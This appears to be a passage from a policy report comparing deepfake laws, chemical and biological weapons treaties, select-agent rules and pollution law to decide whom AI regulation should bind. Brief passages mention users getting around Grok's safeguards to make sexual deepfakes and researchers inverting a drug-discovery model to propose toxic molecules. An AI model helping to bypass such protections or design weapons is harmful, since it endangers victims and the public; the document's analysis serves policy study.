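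The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three yearly reports under that law. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The Commission had not reached a decision as of December 3, 2026. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules.

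In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states accuse it of deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users and of misleading consumers about safety, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company replied that the offenders had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections. Three teenage victims in Tennessee have also sued.

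Users have faced far less. In July xAI sued a user it accused of making child abuse images with Grok, which Harrison Dupré calls the first case of its kind. The company's defence has some merit, because users chose the victims and typed the instructions. But a short instruction was often enough, so in those cases users had little protection to get around.

### How many offenders the law has reached

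Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, almost 11 months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. He had sent real and forged images to at least six women, and a fake video of one victim to her coworkers. *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act* (Hindustan Times) reports that he was already on pre-trial release for similar conduct when federal prosecutors charged him in June 2025, so the earlier charges had not deterred him.

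He was sentenced to 15 years in September, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). Most of that sentence presumably came from the charges of cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, since the new offence carries at most three years. Prosecutors have obtained similar sentences under older laws. A 20-year-old in Iowa who made AI images of 13 minors got 15 years in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026), and an Ohio man who altered pictures of real children got 14. The act adds more for adult victims in states without their own law. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, although at least 45 states do, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*. Because of those state laws, federal convictions understate the total number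 of prosecutions.

South Korea has pursued individuals much harder. In 2024 its legislature made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, and police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes that year. They recorded 1,202 cases, up from 180 in 2023, although a public scandal had encouraged more victims to report. Police can therefore find hundreds of offenders if they make it a priority, but these figures don't measure whether the arrests reduced the number of images.

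The number of tips about AI-related abuse is a poor guide to the number of offenders. TechSpot reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these tips, received more than 1.5 million in 2025. According to Bloomberg, most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI. Removal requests are harder to count, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many they receive or how fast they respond.

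### What changed behaviour most

The Grok episode is the best evidence that access to a tool affects behaviour more than the threat of prosecution does. Criminal law hardly changed in the last week of December 2025. Publishing a forged nude had been a federal crime for seven months, and sharing one had been a crime in England and Wales for almost two years. Then Grok gave users of a large social network an easy tool, and it was soon posting more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. This was not a controlled experiment, and many of the edits were legal, but no explanation other than easier access fits such a sudden rise.

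It is less certain how much the restrictions on Grok reduced the total. The 11-day sample ended before X's promise of January 14, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service. It is also impossible to say which kind of pressure worked, because X faced blocked access, investigations and public anger at the same time. No regulator had yet fined X over the images.

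Elsewhere, action against tools and websites has closed some of them or restricted access to them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024, and within a year 10 of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. Mr. Deepfakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a supplier withdrew its service. Dutch authorities took Motherless, a site where Strahler had posted, offline in May 2026. Some users of these sites probably went elsewhere, but nobody has measured how many.

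Sergey Lagodinsky, a European legislator who helped design the EU ban, chose to target the technology because reprimanding platforms had not solved the problem, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. Her criticism is fair for Grok, which was part of a very large platform, but the Act's duties to assess and reduce risks don't apply to a small nudification app with its own website. The Commission is now using both laws. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

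### Why individuals are hard to bind

Strahler's victims could lead the police to him because he called and messaged them. An offender who posts once from an anonymous account is much harder to find, and the police often need the platform's help to do it. Harrison Dupré reports that more than 90% of xAI's tips to the national clearing house were useless because they lacked key information. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material but lets them decide most of what a report contains. A stricter reporting duty on companies would make the rules on individuals easier to enforce.

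A low chance of being caught weakens even a severe penalty. In a hypothetical case where one published image in 100,000 led to the maximum two-year sentence for images of adults, the average punishment would be about ten minutes in prison per image. The real chance is much higher for someone who harasses a person they know.

Many offenders are children. Of the 682 people arrested over sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, 548 were teenagers. In 2024 a Spanish youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for spreading AI nudes of girls they knew, and Spanish law did not allow charges against those under 14. Long sentences would be the wrong response to most of these cases, and a 13-year-old may not know that making a sexual deepfake is a crime. Schools and parents can intervene sooner than courts can, and an app that blocks the request prevents the offence.

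Users and tools can also be abroad. A British prosecutor can charge a man in Leeds but will struggle to extradite one from a country where his conduct isn't a crime. App stores and search engines are more useful in these cases because they can hide a foreign app from local users without identifying anyone.

These measures do little against a model on a home computer. The British offence of creating an image applies there, but police will usually discover it only if they search the device for another reason. The EU ban may persuade developers to build safer models in future, but they can't recall the weights they have already published. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German digital rights group, argued that open-source developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when someone else bypasses those precautions. The final law is largely consistent with this, and under it, which corrections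 are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system. That is fair to developers, but it leaves only the criminal law to deal with many determined home users.

### Free speech and the limits of punishment

The US Constitution makes it especially hard to regulate what people do at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material. In August 2026, Cole reports, a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment also protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing them. The ruling doesn't protect forgeries of real people, and protecting those people's dignity and privacy is a much stronger reason for punishment. But it may make American legislators cautious about banning tools that people can use at home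 to produce both kinds of image.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that speech on matters of public concern generally gets more protection, which helps to explain why the act's rules on publication make an exception for it. The act also covers only forgeries that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real image. This keeps crude cartoons of politicians legal, but a publisher might argue that a visible "made with AI" label makes a realistic nude legal too, even though the victim would still be humiliated. The EU's definition is better on this point, because it depends on whether the person's face, voice or body looks real, regardless of whether the scene does.

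The 48-hour rule attracts stronger objections than the criminal offence does. Platforms risk a penalty for keeping an illegal image but are immune from claims if they remove a legal one in good faith, so the cautious choice is to delete whatever someone complains about. The act also sets no specific penalty for false requests. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, which added to critics' fears that public figures would use it to remove satire. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that Congress passed the bill with minimal debate. Congress could reduce the risk of wrongful removals, without weakening the criminal offence, by penalising knowingly false requests and letting the person who posted an image appeal.

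### Why bind individuals anyway

Supporters of these laws can argue that sexual deepfakes should be illegal even if most offenders go unpunished, just as few people would legalise theft because most crimes go unpunished. A clear prohibition makes clear to teenagers, schools and employers that making such an image is abuse and not a prank, and gives police a reason to take the first complaint seriously. It also prevents a situation in which the company blames the user but the user has broken no law.

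There is little evidence for the effect on norms. In 2024 Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. People in countries with specific laws still admitted to this, and the researchers concluded that the laws did not deter enough. But the survey came before most of the laws described here, and it couldn't show how many people would have offended without a law.

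The case for a remedy is stronger. An American court must order a convicted publisher to pay restitution and forfeit the images. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would also let victims sue for damages, although many offenders could not pay. A removal request requires neither a conviction nor money from the offender. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim, told The Register that 48 hours is too long to wait for removal and that many victims can't find where to report an image. Still, victims can have a picture taken down without knowing who made it, if it is on a platform the regulator can punish.

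## Chemical and biological weapons: rules that bind states, firms and individuals

Few individuals could make a chemical weapon, but the countries that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention still wanted a ban that covered individuals as well as armies and chemical companies. The treaty took effect in 1997, and every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan has joined it.

### How one treaty binds three kinds of actor

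Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state promises never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so (*General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). It must also destroy any it has. Article I applies above all to armies, whereas the EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold the chlorine it needs to treat water, but chlorine put in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

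Article VI, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, covers the chemical industry. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Sarin, a nerve agent, is on Schedule 1, whose chemicals have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them in a year. Governments file these declarations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, and must let its inspectors in. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law has to make individuals and organisations report the necessary data. The OPCW inspected industrial sites 241 times in 2019.

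Article VII, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to make the ban part of its criminal law. The law must cover every person and organisation on the state's territory, as well as its citizens abroad. Some countries have gone further to stop officials from escaping it. Canada's *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* binds the Crown, and Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act rules out official position and a superior's orders as defences.

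The size thresholds in Article VI apply only to reporting and inspection. A chemist who makes a gram of sarin to poison a neighbour commits a crime, even though the amount is far below those thresholds. By contrast, American frontier AI laws impose no duties on a developer below their compute threshold.

### What inspectors could count

The convention's main achievement is the destruction of declared stockpiles. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention puts these at 72,304 tonnes, with 70,493 in the most dangerous category and 1,811 in a less lethal one. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. OPCW staff inspected destruction sites 2,053 times.

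Governments often missed the treaty's deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the last deadline the treaty allowed, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive. No other member punished it for the delay, but it still completed the work, spending tens of billions of dollars and submitting to foreign inspection. That is good evidence that a powerful government will sometimes accept intrusive rules on its own army.

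Chemical attacks did not stop, however. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists documented uses in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. The terrorist group Islamic State used mustard gas in Iraq. In Malaysia, two women smeared a nerve agent on the half-brother of North Korea's leader, an attack that the United States blamed on North Korea. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the 2018 poisoning of a former spy in Salisbury, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. A rule that bound only companies would not have covered any of these attackers.

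The convention also lets police use tear gas and other riot control agents, which armies may not use in war. States must declare these chemicals but don't have to accept routine inspections of them, so the OPCW says it can't verify that states use them only for policing. Laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators collected near the front line. Few governments would give up tear gas at home, so the exception is hard to avoid, but it leaves a legal supply of a chemical that soldiers can misuse.

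### The religious organisation that made sarin

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect with thousands of members, including trained chemists. The Tokyo government registered it as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax advantages and made officials wary of interfering. The sect then built a sarin plant at its compound near Mount Fuji. Its members released the gas in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands.

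When Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law specifically against making or possessing sarin. Police had found chemical traces of it in soil near the sect's compound months earlier. They were preparing a raid, but the sect learned of the plan and attacked first. The Japanese parliament banned sarin within weeks.

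A treaty that bound only states would not have applied to Aum, which was trying to overthrow the government. A law for commercial companies would not have applied to a religious body either, but if it had required chemical suppliers to check unusual customers, it might have exposed the front companies through which Aum bought ingredients. Article VI alone would probably have failed, because a sect secretly preparing an attack won't declare its factory. The criminal ban that Article VII requires would have been the most useful part, since the police could have treated possession of sarin as a crime before anyone used it.

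In October 1995 a court stripped Aum of its status as a religious corporation. Its remaining followers carried on and later renamed the group. A ban that depended on an organisation's legal form would therefore have stopped applying to them, while the criminal law still applied to each member. Japan executed the leader and 12 followers in 2018.

### What the Security Council added

Governments were slow to draw a general lesson from Aum. Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that weapons proliferation by non-state actors did not reach the international agenda until the attacks of September 11, 2001. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* then required every country to pass laws prohibiting such actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and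 financing.

The resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the weapons treaties. It goes beyond criminal law by requiring governments to track and guard dangerous materials and to control exports and border crossings. These measures work before an attack, which matters because prosecution is of little use against people willing to die.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company, a charity and a terrorist all fit this definition if they act on their own. So does a government scientist who secretly takes a pathogen home, because no lawful authority covers the theft. An army that makes a banned weapon on its government's orders fits the definition less easily, and the resolution leaves that case mostly to the treaties.

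One objection is that 15 governments legislated for all the others, and that the council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, which the resolution lets them keep. But the council acted much faster than a treaty conference could have. The resolution lets each country decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", so a government can comply on paper by passing a statute that nobody enforces.

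### Syria's hidden weapons

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. More than 1,400 civilians died, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared 26 sites. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

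Assad had held back some of his chemical weapons. His forces later used sarin and chlorine, and the OPCW identified them as the attackers in several cases. Syria refused to admit the team that the OPCW set up in 2018 to identify perpetrators, so the investigators had to work from outside the country. Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN, and to block a referral to the International Criminal Court.

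In April 2021, almost eight years after Ghouta, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. No member had ever received this sanction before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The penalty *F* in the earlier condition for compliance was the loss of a vote in The Hague. Assad was fighting to stay in power, so that penalty was too small to deter him at any plausible chance of detection. His government was also already under heavy economic sanctions.

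Personal punishment was also difficult while Assad held office. In 2023, French judges issued a warrant for his arrest over the Ghouta attack, but France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a sitting head of state when they issued it. He had fled to Russia by the time of the ruling, and French judges issued a new warrant within days.

The hidden weapons came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

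The search is far from over. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 further sites may have had a role in the programme. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. Inspectors also depend on their hosts for safe roads, mine clearance and medical evacuation.

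Syria shows that a rule can legally bind a government without stopping it. The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but nobody did so in its first 25 years, partly for fear of retaliation in kind. Still, leaving governments out would have been worse. The treaty led to the removal of most of Syria's declared stockpile during a civil war and gave the OPCW a legal basis for investigating the attacks. Syria's duties under it also passed automatically to the government that replaced Assad's.

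### The thumb burn that reached the Supreme Court

Congress carried out Article VII with a 1998 law that forbids any person to possess or use a chemical weapon. The law defines a person to include companies, public institutions, American states and foreign governments. Federal agencies may keep chemical weapons only until they destroy them.

*Bond v. United States*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2014, concerned Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist from Pennsylvania who discovered that her husband was the father of her best friend's baby. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the powder, but once she burned her thumb and treated it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon and stealing mail, and a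 judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine justices voted to overturn the chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the family's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The majority held that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct because Congress had not clearly said that it should apply to purely local crimes, which American states normally prosecute. It suggested that the same chemicals might be weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply.

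Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that the statute's definition plainly covered Bond, and that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible because nobody could now tell which poisonings were federal crimes. He would have struck down the law's application to her as beyond Congress's powers. Three justices took that constitutional view, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*.

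Scalia's complaint about uncertainty is fair, but the uncertainty probably did little practical harm. The government could identify only a handful of prosecutions under the law, most of them for terrorist plots or very dangerous substances, and Pennsylvania could have tried Bond for assault.

The statute's problems came more from how it defined the forbidden act than from whom it bound. A law that bound only companies but defined a weapon as any harmful chemical would have exposed every detergent maker to the same risk. Congress could have covered everyone but required an intention to kill or a chemical on one of the schedules. An AI law that made it a crime for any person to use a model "to cause harm" would have the same problem on a much larger scale, since it would cover using one to write an insulting poem. A ban on using a model to design a nerve agent could safely apply to everyone.

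### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also bans weapons according to their purpose and requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making them. On paper, it covers nearly the same range of actors, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

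The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was not until 1992 that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, officially admitted the military's responsibility.

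Negotiators spent six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The first objection has some force, because a small laboratory can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a few test tubes leave much less evidence than a sarin plant. Yet routine visits would at least have made a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide.

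### Who works with dangerous germs in America

The United States supervises its own laboratories more closely. In 1995 a microbiologist obtained plague bacteria by misrepresenting himself to a supplier, and prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded with rules on transfers, and added rules on possession after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Any laboratory that holds one of the listed germs or toxins, known as select agents, must now register with the government. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access, and checks them again every three years.

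According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 laboratories and other organizations were on the register at the end of 2024. The table shows who they were. The number of people includes some more than once because they worked at several places. Biosafety level 4 is the strictest containment, used for viruses such as Ebola.

| Type of body | Share of registered bodies | People approved | Bodies with a level 4 laboratory |
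|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 36% | 3,517 | 2 |
| State and local government | 29% | 972 | 0 |
| Companies | 17% | 1,221 | 0 |
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 5 |
| Private non-profits | 5% | 752 | 1 |

A rule for companies alone would have covered about a sixth of these bodies, 13% of the approvals and no level 4 laboratory. Frontier AI is almost the opposite, because companies hold nearly all the leading models. Drafters need to know who holds the dangerous materials or technology before deciding that actors other than companies are too few to matter.

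The programme barred 18 people and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It received no reports of theft and nine of lost material, most of which were record-keeping errors. It also received 273 reports of releases, which usually meant that a worker might have been exposed. None of the releases made anybody ill. These figures are encouraging, but laboratories report most incidents themselves, and a database check won't find a dangerous person with a clean record.

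Enforcement against federal laboratories has been weaker when it comes to fines. Wikipedia's *Select Agent Program* cites testimony from a lawyer for the health department's inspector general, whose office had sent violation notices to five federal bodies, three universities and two other private organisations, but had fined no federal agency. By contrast, Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report infections among its staff.

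The regulator can still suspend a federal laboratory's work. In July 2019 it halted select-agent work at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with the system for decontaminating waste water. The institute began a limited restart in November. Suspension hurts an agency even when a fine would not, because it stops the agency from doing its job. The two departments that run the programme inspect each other's laboratories so that neither inspects its own. Pollution records can be used to test whether public bodies comply this well with ordinary regulation.

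### The anthrax letters

Fort Detrick was also linked to the worst biological attack in American history. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government suspected another scientist for years and paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit. It then concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army institute. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

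The case against Ivins never went to trial. The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues still doubt that he did it. But only a limited number of laboratories held the strain, so the attacker is still much more likely to have been an insider at a government, university or contractor laboratory than an amateur.

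If the FBI was right, an exemption for state laboratories would have covered the laboratory that posed the danger. Fort Detrick had the guards, security clearances and public mission that are the usual reasons for trusting such laboratories. These protected its germs against outsiders, but not against a trusted employee with access. A panel of psychiatrists later found that Ivins's medical history should have barred him from such work, so closer vetting might have helped. Since 2012, staff with access to the most dangerous agents have had to undergo ongoing suitability checks.

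The anthrax letters show that a rule should cover a laboratory because of what it holds, whoever owns it. They don't show that government laboratories are more dangerous than others, because one attacker in several decades is too few for a comparison and the government ran many of the laboratories that held anthrax.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The weapons conventions already forbid some uses of AI. Someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help breaks the same criminal law as someone who uses a textbook. Two civil society representatives asked members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to act early on dangers from AI (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025, *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*). A 2022 report by scientists at an American drug discovery company gave them some reason to worry. The scientists had reversed the goal of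 a model that normally avoids toxicity, and it proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. They made none of the chemicals and aimed only to warn people.

Turning a list of molecules into a weapon is difficult. Aum had money, chemists and a factory, but the sarin it used on the subway was impure. Chemical weapons also require physical ingredients, which sellers can refuse to supply, customs officers can seize and inspectors can weigh. Model weights are files, so an inspector who watches a government delete one copy can't know whether another exists, and a thief can take a copy while leaving the original in place. The closest AI equivalent to a scarce ingredient is the thousands of advanced chips needed to train a leading model. Controls on chips could limit who develops such models, but would do little about those already released.

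Biology lies between these extremes. Germs multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and genetic sequences are information that anyone can copy. In 2018 Canadian researchers described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. As DNA synthesis gets cheaper, biology will become more like software, and controlling physical samples will give less protection.

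The other major difference is that the conventions ban weapons, while an AI model is a tool for almost anything. This difference is smaller than it appears, because the chemical convention also allows dangerous chemicals to be used for peaceful purposes. Inspectors can often infer the purpose from the type and quantity of a chemical. A tonne of sarin, for example, has no use on a farm. The same AI model can write a school essay or plan an attack, and only the user's requests show which. A company can check requests on its own servers, but checks on home computers would raise the privacy problem that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. Even in chemical plants, Article VI of the chemical convention requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion.

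Governments also gave up less in the chemical treaty than they would under proposed treaties to limit AI development by everyone. By the 1990s, the largest armies had better weapons than gas and knew that masks and protective suits blunted a gas attack. AI development has enormous civilian and military value, so success with chemical weapons gives only limited reason to expect an AI treaty to succeed.

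The select-agent rules are a closer model for governing powerful AI weights that their developer has not released. Similar rules could require any organisation holding such weights, whether a company, a university or an army laboratory, to register, guard the weights and vet the people with access. These duties would make sense only while the weights stayed secret, because vetting staff would achieve little if anyone could download them.

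## Pollution law: what happens when governments must obey the same rules as firms

Power stations owned by cities and by companies can burn the same fuel, and American law holds them to the same limits on air pollution. Cities and companies also both own hospitals and water utilities. This makes environmental law a good test of whether governments comply with rules as well as firms do. In most fields the comparison is harder because governments and firms do different work.

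In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro compared thousands of public and private facilities under two federal laws. Earlier research consisted almost entirely of case studies.

| Type of facility | Total | Public | Law | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 3,102 | 346 (11%) | Clean Air Act | 2000–2011 |
| Hospitals | 1,009 | 186 (18%) | Clean Air Act | 2000–2011 |
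| Water utilities serving at least 10,000 people | 4,277 | 3,797 (89%) | Safe Drinking Water Act | 2010–2013 |

For each power plant and hospital, they recorded whether a regulator had found it out of compliance at any point in the year and whether it was a "high-priority violator", which usually meant that it had broken a pollution limit. For water utilities, they counted two kinds of violation. A utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or if it skips a required treatment, and a monitoring violation if it fails to take samples, test them properly or report the results. Monitoring violations are the better guide to how well a utility is managed, because it can always take samples but can't control how dirty its river is.

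Konisky and Teodoro then used regressions to control for other differences. For power plants and hospitals, these included size and recent inspections. For water utilities, they included the number of customers, the water source and a rough measure of the system's age. Every regression also controlled for the state, the year, the facility's record in the previous year, and the county's poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up.

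### Violations and penalties

Public facilities did worse on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant.

| | Average for all facilities | Extra for public ones, relative to the average | Extra in absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital out of compliance in a year | 11% | 9% | 1 percentage point |
| Plant or hospital a high-priority violator | 5% | 20% | 1 percentage point |
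| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 14% | 0.02 |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 29% | 0.18 |

The absolute differences are small. In a given year, about one more facility would be out of compliance among 100 public power plants and hospitals than among 100 similar private ones. But if the same gap applied to all 3,797 public water utilities, they would commit about 76 extra health violations and 680 extra monitoring violations a year.

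The relative figures for water also depend on the baseline. The 14% and 29% express the gap as a share of the average for all utilities in the data. The model's coefficients imply about 62% more health violations and 73% more monitoring violations at a public utility than at a private one that matches it on every control, although the numbers being compared are small.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. Regulators were about 20% (5 percentage points) less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that had broken the Clean Air Act than a private one. They were also slightly less likely to take any punitive measure against it, and 3 percentage points less likely to take formal action against a public water utility than a private one, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every facility, so the gaps really occurred.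 That is true, but chance could easily have produced them, so they are poor evidence that regulators treat owners differently.

### Why public bodies might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation starts with how utilities pay for compliance. A private utility that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers. The manager of a public utility that needs the same filter has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates or taxes, and those officials may lose votes for doing it.

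Public bodies also have allies who can change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam, which threatened a rare fish. Congress then exempted the dam. Private firms lobby too, but Konisky and Teodoro expect agencies to succeed more often.

Finally, punishing a government agency is difficult for the regulator. It may depend on the agency's services, its officials may sympathise with fellow public servants, and the agency may get the penalty overturned. The regulator also can't threaten to close the agency, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would be unable to do with the navy.

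In the earlier condition for compliance, these points mean that *C* is higher for governments than for firms, while *p* and *R* are lower. *R* is lower because a public water utility has no customers to lose to a rival. Konisky and Teodoro assume that governments and firms face the same fine.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish what causes the gap. Public ownership isn't randomly assigned, so a public hospital may have older boilers and poorer patients than a private one, and county statistics capture these differences only roughly. If poverty causes most of the gap, money for repairs would help more than tougher penalties.

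The results also depend on which facilities are compared. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still looked slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The drinking water pattern held for federal, state, local and tribal utilities. The air pollution pattern did not hold for tribal facilities, and it held for state facilities only on some measures. The enforcement results were mixed across levels of government. Some of these groups were very small.

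Other studies of drinking water had partly similar results. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro point out that their results show several differences between public and private systems. In 2018, Allaire, Wu and Lall found that private ownership was associated with better compliance among 17,900 American water systems from 1982 to 2015.

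Even a real gap in compliance would not prove that governments should sell their utilities. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. In *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggested subsidies, stronger agency leadership and better incentives for regulators.

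The study also can't show how much these public bodies would have polluted if they had been exempt, because the law applied to all of them. That limits its use in deciding whom an AI law should bind. But most of the bodies complied in a typical year, which makes it hard to argue that binding public bodies is pointless.

### When a state can fine the federal government

Only 137 of the public facilities in the study were federal. Federal agencies have sovereign immunity, which cities generally lack. The Supreme Court decided how far that immunity extends in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992).

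In 1986 Ohio sued the Energy Department for breaking federal and state laws on water pollution and hazardous waste at its uranium processing plant in Fernald. The department accepted that it needed permits like any other polluter, and that a court could impose "coercive" fines to make it obey an order. It objected only to "punitive" fines, which punish past violations.

The Supreme Court agreed with the department, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. Congress must waive immunity in unmistakable terms, and it had not done so here. Both laws treated the United States as a "person" when citizens sued it, but not when a court imposed punitive fines. An AI law that lists agencies among the actors it binds could also leave them exempt from such fines if its penalty section used a narrower definition.

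Ohio argued that agencies would never comply without punitive fines. The court replied that coercive fines can be just as expensive. But coercive fines start only after somebody has discovered the violation, gone to court, won an order and seen the agency disobey it. Until then, the agency pays no fines for breaking the law, and the court admitted that some agencies might take advantage of this.

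Congress responded less than six months later with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states impose punitive fines on federal agencies under the hazardous waste law. It also required the EPA to inspect federal hazardous waste sites every year. But it did not amend the other pollution laws, so a state's powers still depend on what the agency has polluted.

| Law | Can a state fine a federal agency for past violations? |
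|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Yes, since 1992 |
| Drinking water | Yes, since 1996 |
| Water pollution (Clean Water Act) | No |
| Air pollution (Clean Air Act) | Federal appeals courts disagree |

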